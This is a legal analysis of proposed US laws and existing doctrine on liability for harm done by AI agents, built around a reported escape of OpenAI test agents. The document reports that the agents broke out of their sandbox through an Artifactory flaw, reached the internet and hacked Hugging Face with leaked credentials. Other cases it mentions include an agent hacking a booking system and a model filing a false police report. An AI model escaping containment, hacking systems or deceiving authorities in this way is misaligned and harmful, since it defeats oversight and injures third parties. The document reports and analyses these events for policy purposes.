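The 1998 summary is also the likely source of the bill's exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, for which the claimant need not propose an alternative. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, points out that the bill does not define the phrase. The institute's examples include an exploding novelty cigar, which is dangerous and has almost no use. If courts keep to that meaning, the exception will rarely help claimants against a general-purpose agent, because such agents do useful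 work, but it might help them against a product used mainly to break into computers.

Two other provisions would make a victim's case easier to prove. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a laboratory could not defend itself by saying that nobody had designed its agent to hack. A court could also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and the incident did not result solely from something else. This would help a hospital that cannot examine how the laboratory trained its model. But courts have little experience of what ordinarily makes an agent break into a network, and a developer could argue that operators' instructions cause such break-ins as often as defects do.

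### Operators and claimants under the AI LEAD Act

The bill is lenient toward operators. It would treat an operator as a developer only if the operator substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose and so caused the harm. The reckless version of the debt-collection firm, which leaves its agent running unwatched after two earlier break-ins, is the kind of operator the AI Agent Accountability Act targets. But because the firm is using the agent to trace accounts, as the laboratory intended, it would normally owe the hospital nothing under this bill. The hospital could still sue it for negligence under state law.

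An exception applies when the hospital cannot get its money from the laboratory, for instance because the laboratory is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The firm may then be liable to the same extent as the laboratory, and can try to recover the money from it afterward. An American business that licenses a model from a foreign laboratory could therefore have to pay for that laboratory's mistakes. The bill would reduce this risk by requiring foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. If the laboratory is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against an operator that has neither modified nor misused the system.

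The definition of a substantial modification also affects open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. It excludes changes that the developer authorized or "reasonably anticipated". A developer that publishes a model's weights can expect somebody to remove the safeguards, so a court could decide that removing them is not a substantial modification. The developer would then remain exposed to liability.

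The bill forbids developers' contracts and terms of service from waiving rights, ruling out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limiting liability for harm the bill covers. Any such term would be unenforceable, probably including a clause that bars customers from joining a class action. The ban would mainly help customers and businesses that license models, since the hospital has no contract with either company.

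The bill lets the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue in federal court. The list omits companies, but the heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant includes corporations. A judge would have to choose between the heading and the list, and the list is the provision that grants the right to sue. If the judge followed the list, neither Hugging Face nor a hospital corporation could bring a claim, though a patient whose surgery the hospital canceled could. If the sponsors meant to protect businesses, they could fix this by adding one word to the list.

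Successful claimants could obtain damages, an injunction and attorney fees. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the bill does not set their amount. It creates no crimes. Claimants would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, compared with two years under the CFAA. For children, the four years would begin only at 18. Tying the deadline to knowledge of the cause would help victims of agents, who may learn of an attack before they learn whose agents were responsible, as Hugging Face did.

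The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier. In principle it could therefore cover the events of July 2026, which a new criminal law could not. But it would be hard to apply to them, because both the design test and the strict liability provision refer to the system's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", and most of the activity in the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own use, so the drafters evidently wanted to cover some internal systems, but they wrote these two provisions for products that are sold or distributed.

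The sponsors mainly argue that lawsuits will make companies careful without rules on how to build their products. The bill prescribes no particular steps in development, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, the children's group Fairplay and an AI company, Bria AI. The bill's findings cite teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, but do not address hacking.

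### The CLAIM Act

On October 7, 2026, six days after Hawley and Murphy announced their bill, Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, whose name stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

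The headline of Trahan's release, distributed by Targeted News Service, refers to harms caused by AI developers' agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which addresses the hospital's position. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes suits for damages by people harmed by "emerging artificial intelligence systems," so the draft may cover more than agents. These accounts all concern civil suits against developers, and none mentions prosecution or an operator's liability for its own carelessness.

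Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That is strict liability, but the description could fit a narrow rule or a broad one. Under a product rule like the one in the AI LEAD Act, the hospital would still need to prove that the agent was defective, whereas a broader rule would require it to prove only that the agent caused its loss.

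The broader rule would need some limit, because agents can cause losses lawfully. A purchasing agent that outbids a rival company costs the rival money, but few people would argue that the rival should be able to sue. The word "misconduct" in the draft's title suggests one possible limit, which is to make the developer pay only when its agent does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, such as breaking into a hospital's network. This would also address a concern that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raised with Bloomberg. Stanciuc reports that Weil warned that current law might leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

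Under Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, a developer would be liable regardless of what it knew or how careful it was, but only for damages. Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would require proof of fault and could then send someone to prison. Congress could pass both, since a rule about compensation does not prevent a separate rule about punishment.

### The Blackburn draft and the GUARD Act

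Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. The draft, nearly 300 pages long, combines product liability with a duty of care for chatbots. Blackburn had not formally introduced it two days later, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

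Title VII, on product liability, largely repeats the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, with the same exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design. Operators would be liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. Contracts could not waive claimants' rights.

The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* may differ from the AI LEAD Act in who can sue. The section-by-section summary from Senator Blackburn's office lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general and "private actors". Private actors would ordinarily include companies, so Hugging Face might have a claim under this draft that it would lack under the AI LEAD Act. However, the summary covers the whole title in a few lines, and the phrase may be imprecise.

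Title I contains the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for someone else's safety. Senator Blackburn's office describes it as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The hospital did not use the agent that shut down its computers, so it would have to rely on Title VII. Barnes & Thornburg describes Title I as a duty for chatbots and explains that a violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The commission enforces that statute, and private people cannot sue under it.

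The draft would also create federal crimes for chatbots that solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct or encourage self-harm, with fines of up to $100,000 per offense. Its other titles cover topics such as copyright, political bias in AI systems, and the electricity costs of data centers. Barnes & Thornburg asks whether Congress can assemble a coalition for such a mixture. The liability provisions would probably have a better chance in a separate bill, where senators could not vote them down over a copyright dispute.

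The crimes closely resemble those in the GUARD Act (S. 3062), which Hawley introduced on October 28, 2025, with 19 cosponsors from both parties, including Murphy, Durbin and Blackburn. The bill's original text (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2025) covered chatbots that accept open-ended questions and generate new answers, but not those limited to a narrow subject. It would have required companies to verify users' ages and keep minors from using chatbots designed to simulate friendship or therapy.

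That version made it a crime to design, develop or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it poses a risk of soliciting minors for sexually explicit conduct. A parallel offense applied to chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Each carried a fine of up to $100,000 and no prison term. A company could have been guilty of the solicitation offense before its chatbot had spoken to any child, because the offense did not require harm. The fault requirement was also unusually loose. Recklessness ordinarily means ignoring a substantial risk of harm, but here a prosecutor could have argued that the company had ignored the possibility of a risk, even an insubstantial one.

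The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on May 11. By then it had replaced the entire original text, so the vote is evidence of broad support for criminal penalties in this area, but not for each of the terms above. Senators of both parties may also find it easier to punish companies whose chatbots endanger children than companies whose agents break into servers. Children are more sympathetic victims, and the company intends its chatbot to talk to people, even if it does not intend what the chatbot tells them. The GUARD Act would not help Hugging Face or the hospital, but it shows that Congress has already considered making AI companies criminally liable for recklessness about what their systems might do.

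### The RISE Act and the boundary of recklessness

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would reduce AI developers' liability by creating a safe harbor from civil suits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or financial advisers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the system and explain its known limitations to the professionals who use it.

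Suppose a radiologist relies on an AI system that misses a tumor. The patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer, if the developer had published the required documents. Lummis argued in a statement to NBC News that licensed professionals "are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". This argument is strongest when the professional can check the system's answer before acting on it, as a radiologist can by looking at the scan, and much weaker when an agent takes thousands of steps that nobody reads.

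The bill creates no new right to sue and no penalty. It would serve as a defense in lawsuits brought mostly under state law. It would rarely apply to a hacking incident. A debt-collection firm does not practice a learned profession in the bill's sense, and the hospital is not the firm's client. OpenAI's agents were not serving any professional when they attacked Hugging Face. According to NBC News, the bill would also exclude self-driving vehicles and give no immunity to developers that act recklessly or commit willful misconduct.

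Recklessness is therefore an important threshold both in bills that would expand liability and in one that would limit it. It was enough to make a company criminally liable under the original GUARD Act, and it would be enough to make an operator criminally liable under the most likely reading of the AI Agent Accountability Act. The RISE Act, which Lummis wrote to protect developers, would not protect them if they were reckless. None of the sponsors proposes to shield a company that knew of a serious danger and ignored it. They disagree about companies that were merely careless, which the AI LEAD Act would hold liable and the RISE Act would often excuse. They also disagree about companies that were careful but whose products still caused harm, which would have to pay only under strict liability.

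This agreement is limited because the consequences of proving recklessness differ so much. A prosecutor must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. A plaintiff who proves it under the RISE Act only removes a defense and must still win the underlying case. The RISE Act's conditions could also make recklessness easier to prove, because a developer that publishes a list of its system's known failures has documented that it knew of those risks. The developer could answer that it warned the professionals who used the system. That argument is strong if a warning was a sufficient response to the danger, but weak if the developer could easily have fixed the fault.

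Like the Hawley–Murphy measure, all these proposals lapse with the current Congress in January 2027. Durbin and Lummis did not seek reelection in 2026, so other senators would have to take up their bills. Hawley, who cosponsored the AI LEAD Act and sponsored the GUARD Act, could reintroduce both.

| Proposal | Systems | Who is liable | Fault | Who may sue or prosecute | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
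| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | AI agents; definition unpublished | Operators and developers, for hacking | Operators: probably recklessness. Developers: negligence, according to the published summary | US and state attorneys general; victims' rights unclear | Criminal penalties and civil liability; amounts unpublished | Announced October 1, 2026; reports differ on introduction |
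| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (Durbin, Hawley) | Almost any software that predicts, recommends, acts or decides | Developers; operators that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, or when the developer cannot pay | Negligence, false warranty, or a defect without fault | US and state attorneys general, individuals and classes; companies doubtful | Damages, injunctions, fees; civil penalties in federal cases | Introduced September 29, 2025; sent to Judiciary Committee |
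| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | AI agents, possibly other AI systems | Developers | None; may require a defect | People harmed, including third parties | Damages | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn) | AI systems; separate duty for chatbots | Developers; operators that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Product claims as in the AI LEAD Act; reasonable care toward users | US and state attorneys general, private parties; Federal Trade Commission for the chatbot duty | Civil liability; fines of up to $100,000 for chatbot crimes | Discussion draft, March 18, 2026 |
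| GUARD Act, S. 3062 (Hawley), as introduced | General-purpose chatbots | Anyone who designs, develops or offers one | Knowledge or reckless disregard, for the crimes | Federal prosecutors, for the crimes | Fines of up to $100,000 per offense | Reported to the Senate May 11, 2026, with a new text |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | AI systems that professionals use for clients | Shields developers that publish documentation | No shield for recklessness or willful misconduct | No new right to sue | Immunity from civil suits | Introduced June 2025 |

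## The view that existing law is enough

The Trump administration doubts the bill sponsors' view that victims of runaway AI agents need help from Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expect existing liability law to achieve this better than new rules would. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on September 25 that this was not the time for new laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson would consider new powers only once product liability and consumer protection law had proved inadequate. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired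 the FTC under President Biden, also wants officials to enforce existing laws against dangerous AI products, though she could still favor new statutes.

### The argument for leaving the matter to judges

The common law is the set of rules that judges develop by deciding disputes and following earlier decisions. Ohm told senators that it is "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations, according to Roll Call. The history of manufacturers' liability supports this, because courts expanded it without new statutes. Early in the twentieth century, a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and injured him. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the older rule a manufacturer usually owed a duty only to people it had a contract with. But in 1916 New York's highest court let him recover from Buick, because a carmaker can foresee that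 a badly made car will injure whoever rides in it. Courts elsewhere followed. In 1963 the California Supreme Court went further and made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products.

A judge who applies existing law to an AI agent hears evidence from both sides about a real accident and decides only that case. Courts in other states can ignore a bad decision. The duty to take reasonable care also adjusts to new technology without an amendment. A jury could find that precautions that were adequate for an AI agent in 2025 are careless in 2027. Congress would have to define an AI agent and choose a level of fault now, based on a few months of incidents.

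Mistakes in statutes also tend to last. Congress wrote the CFAA's ban on negligent-design suits in 2001 with ordinary programs in mind. The ban now also obstructs victims of AI agents, and Congress has not changed it in 25 years. If a court had made that rule, the court hearing the first case about an AI agent could have decided that software that breaks into computers is different from an email program with a bug.

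This argument covers only civil liability, because federal courts cannot create crimes. Ohm doesn't accept its conclusion. "We do need new laws that meet this critical moment," Ohm testified, according to Liu, and the strict liability that Ohm recommended would also cover damage to critical infrastructure. Judges also cannot develop the law unless somebody sues, and Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by late September, when an outside group did. If Hugging Face had sued, it would have needed to prove different things depending on the doctrine it chose.

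### Negligence

Plaintiffs would rely mainly on negligence law. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that courts will not impose strict liability on AI companies under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates.

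Duty is probably the easiest part. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, even if they have no contract with the victim. OpenAI could object that an agent with internet access can reach almost any computer, so a duty to Hugging Face would be a duty to nearly everyone, but drivers already owe a duty to everyone on the road. Courts are also more willing to find a duty when the defendant created the danger than when it failed to protect a stranger from somebody else, and OpenAI started these agents itself. The laboratory in the debt-collection example would have a better argument against duty, because the firm set that agent to work.

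To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose constant monitoring of a test costs $200,000 and would remove a 5 percent chance of a $10 million break-in. The expected loss is $500,000, so a company that skipped the monitoring would be negligent. Nobody has reliable numbers like these for AI agents yet. Calo notes that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, which makes a breach harder to prove.

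A court need not wait for the industry to agree on such norms. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather reports. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. His decision weakens one of OpenAI's public arguments. When California sued OpenAI in November, a spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A jury could take this as evidence that the problem is hard, but it could also conclude that every laboratory had been careless.

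The evidence against OpenAI is unusually detailed because the company published much of it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes a complaint that relies on OpenAI's technical report. The agents had no route out of the test environment except an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool that stores software. The complaint alleges that they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet by May 26 and took administrator control of it on June 26. According to the complaint, OpenAI shut down the compromised copy on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the main steps of the attack on Hugging Face took place on July 10 and 11.

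Those dates would also help Hugging Face prove causation. OpenAI could dispute whether another filter or alarm would have stopped the agents, but the agents could not have attacked when they did if OpenAI had kept the evaluations switched off. Defendants in hacking cases often argue that a criminal's independent decision was the real cause of the loss, but OpenAI could not argue that here because no outside criminal was involved.

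The harm must also have been foreseeable, though only in its general nature. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit weaknesses in software, so it would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. It has a better argument for reducing the damages. The agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials, and if a California jury found Hugging Face partly at fault for the leak, it would reduce Hugging Face's damages in proportion.

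Few victims will have such a well-documented case. But a plaintiff whose suit survives the early stages can demand internal documents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, therefore exaggerates in calling proof of negligence or of a defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside the laboratories. Courts can also sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

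Carelessness is harder to infer when an agent breaks out of a test than when a driver runs a red light, because nobody knows how often agents escape from careful companies. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could mean that all three were careless, or that ordinary care is not enough to contain these systems. Documents may also be slow to arrive. California has subpoena power, and its attorney general complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, a private company should expect a long fight to get the documents it needs.

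### The economic loss rule

Hugging Face could prove all of this and still recover very little. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally reject negligence claims for financial harm that does not result from an injury to the plaintiff's body or property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. Courts are reluctant to allow unlimited claims over one careless act, and financial harm spreads from customers to shops to suppliers.

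Most of Hugging Face's known costs were for investigation and repair. The company would argue that the agents damaged its property when they took over its servers. That argument is good if an agent has ruined a machine, weaker if it has corrupted data, and very weak if it has only copied files, because courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. In the hospital example, a patient whose condition worsened when surgery was canceled has a physical injury, so the rule would not affect that claim. The hospital's lost revenue is a financial loss, which it would have to connect to damaged equipment.

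A court could decide that the rule's purpose does not apply to a company whose own servers the agents entered. Hugging Face was the target, while the shops near the gas leak suffered only because other people had left. The researchers who could not use Hugging Face's site for a few days would be more like the shops. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied the rule flexibly in 2018, letting employees of a medical center sue their employer for financial losses after hackers stole their personal data. But a federal appeals court rejected a suit that year by banks that wanted a grocery chain to pay for card fraud after hackers got into its payment system. Neither case concerned a company whose own software did the hacking.

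The rule does not bar recovery that a statute allows. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer sue for compensation, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. That would cover much of what Hugging Face spent, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI knowingly accessed its systems, a difficulty similar to the one under the CFAA.

### Product liability

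Under product liability law, Hugging Face would have less to prove about carelessness, but it would have to show that the agent was a product and had a defect. The main ruling on AI software came on May 21, 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

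That distinction would favor a hacked company. A chatbot's words are arguably expression, but few people would say the same of an agent using stolen credentials to enter a server. However, Conway was deciding only whether the suit could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree. In 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let users sue for negligence, while a federal judge in the same state examined the apps feature by feature and allowed some product claims.

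In May 2026 Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over psychological harm he attributes to ChatGPT, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. His six claims include product liability. Like Garcia, Hebert alleges harm from conversations with a released product, so a ruling would give little guidance on an agent that attacks a stranger's computers.

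Hugging Face's position as a bystander should not be a serious obstacle. In 1969 the California Supreme Court let people in one car sue the maker of another car whose defect had caused a collision, reasoning that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they cannot inspect the product or choose a different one. The larger difficulty, as under the AI LEAD Act, is that product liability applies to those who sell or distribute products, and most of the attack came from an unreleased prototype. A hospital attacked by a commercially licensed agent would not have that problem, but it would still face the economic loss rule, which also limits product liability claims.

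### Employers' liability for agents

An employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. Applied to AI agents, this rule would let Hugging Face win without showing that OpenAI's staff had done anything wrong. But the rule applies only if the employee committed a tort, which means breaching a legal duty. The law imposes duties on people and organizations, and LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent has none to breach.

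A court could still ask whether a human who did the same things as the agent would have committed a tort. A human who broke in with stolen credentials fairly obviously would have. LawAI, a legal research organization, warns that the comparison will work less well as agents behave less like people, for example by copying themselves and delegating work to the copies. Hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were already cooperating through a shared channel. A court would have to decide whether to compare them to one human intruder or to several hundred, some of whom only passed on messages.

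American courts have a simpler option in the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The legal word "agent" is therefore misleading for software. Ferguson takes the same view, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody asks what to do about the tool. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate.

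Calling an agent a tool prevents a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't show that the company was at fault. A person who uses a tool is normally liable for using it carelessly or with bad intent, so Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence. Ferguson's example is also easier than the real case, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

### The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices

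The FTC can act against unfair business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. People whose data is on a server that an agent attacks have no practical way to avoid the injury. The commission would find it harder to show that the injury was substantial, and OpenAI would argue that dangerous-capability tests have benefits because they reveal what a model can do before its release.

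The commission has used this power before in computer security cases. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the Wyndham hotel group, whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the commission's order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because the order was too vague to enforce. The FTC would therefore have to tell an AI company specifically what to change, and it may not yet know which measures keep an agent contained.

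Ferguson has also argued for a narrow reading of the power. In 2024, when he was a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalize Rytr for offering an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for how others might misuse it. The commission withdrew the order in 2025, after he became chair. A case against OpenAI would be consistent with that position, since OpenAI ran the agents itself and the break-in actually happened. A case against a laboratory whose customer misused an agent would be much closer to the Rytr case.

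Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR by the end of September 2026. On October 14 the FTC formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29. President Trump called the commitments only "morally binding", but a company that breaks a public promise to its customers may be committing a deceptive practice.

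None of this is likely to cover Hugging Face's costs. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission's main power to seek court orders does not let it recover money for consumers. The commission can still obtain orders that change how a company operates.

### The September lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

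On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. CNBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to Constantin. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing another's computers "knowingly and without permission", or causing someone else to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

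LASST didn't own the computers, so it could not use the part of that law that compensates owners. It relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks some other law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours on the incident instead of other projects, including three briefings for regulators, civil society and the public. This may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a doctors' association's suit against an insurer, provided the organization was pursuing its existing mission and not merely preparing to sue.

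OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Its best defense is probably that it did not knowingly access anything. LASST cites a California statute, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still show what OpenAI knew. The complaint quotes an agent that described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", but that is evidence about the agent rather than about OpenAI. LASST would do better to emphasize what OpenAI's staff knew by early July, and to argue that continuing the tests with that knowledge amounts to knowingly causing access.

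The suit seeks an injunction and attorney fees, but no damages. The proposed order would forbid OpenAI to "knowingly" access computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents. Even a complete victory might therefore leave unclear whether the order covers the next unintended break-in. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face was taking no action, for what Whitmer called "structural reasons". A damages claim from Hugging Face would be a much better test of negligence law.

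### Suits by states and the November suit by nonprofits

California's own suit, filed on November 16, avoids much of the difficulty over intent, because the state can try to prove its allegations without showing that anybody wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the public shares, such as clean air or a clear road. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and focuses on decisions that people made. He alleges that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public with assurances that its test environments were secure.

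Courts differ over how far public nuisance law extends. A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint knowing it was dangerous, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing. A cyberattack on one company may not look like an injury to a public right, but California argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anything connected to the internet. If a court agrees, Hugging Face might also be able to sue, because California law allows private claims by anyone a public nuisance has specially injured.

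Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, over the safety of ChatGPT. Its Attorney General relies on the state's unfair practices statute and the common law. On September 28, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. If the filing contributed to that decision, existing law changed OpenAI's conduct before any judge had ruled. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including the attack itself. Other suits, brought in eight states, concern harms such as dangerous medical advice, according to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026).

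Four nonprofits made the most ambitious use of existing law on November 12, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Whitmer and the law firm that worked on LASST's suit. The nonprofits too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

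The nonprofits object to five practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Only hacking is clearly illegal already, and the nonprofits would still have to address the mental state that hacking law requires. For the other four, they would have to persuade the judge that the practice is unfair or a nuisance even though no statute forbids it. California judges can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy, and a request to halt AI development at five companies would give them an obvious reason to decline.

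General laws can still be useful because they cover more than hacking. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs, describes an attempted hack of the University of New Mexico's digital library, an entry into an Australian government health database, and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking, so it would probably not apply to the false report. Under general laws, a court can consider whether almost any conduct was careless or unfair.

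### Questions no court has settled

By November 13, no court had reported a ruling on the nonprofits' claims. Existing law gives a physically injured person an ordinary negligence claim against a careless company, and it lets a state challenge both a dangerous test and misleading statements about it. Whether a company left with repair bills can recover them is much less clear. No court appears to have decided whether a laboratory "knowingly" causes access when it knows that its agents have escaped but not where they will go, or whether an escape is itself evidence of carelessness.

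The standard of care is also unsettled. A court could treat the controls and audits described in the White House commitments as evidence of what a reasonable laboratory does, even though the companies accepted them voluntarily. That would give juries something definite to apply, but it would also let the largest companies influence the standard by which courts judge them. Ferguson raised a similar concern about legislation when he warned against listening only to established companies.

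The suits over the Hugging Face attack will not show how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator, because OpenAI was both. Axios describes a case in which the developer and user were separate. An Australian asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The developer could have built an agent that refused to do this, and the user could have told it to stop if the class was full. Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. A jury could divide the blame this way under existing negligence law, but it would have no earlier verdict on an AI agent to guide it.

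## The case for a federal statute

Senators Hawley and Murphy want a federal statute before a jury reaches the first verdict on an AI agent. At the September hearing, LaCasse reported, Hawley complained that AI executives admit to a serious problem and then add, "But we're not responsible for it." He also objected that the companies want to be exempt from antitrust law and to write their own regulations. A liability law fits that view of the industry, because Congress can make companies pay for damage without taking their advice on how to prevent it.

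### The sponsors' argument

Senator Hawley treats an AI agent as a product. He told the hearing that if a company recklessly makes an agent that does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible," according to Roll Call. He made the same argument for the AI LEAD Act in 2025. Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, and his office quoted him asking why AI should be any different.

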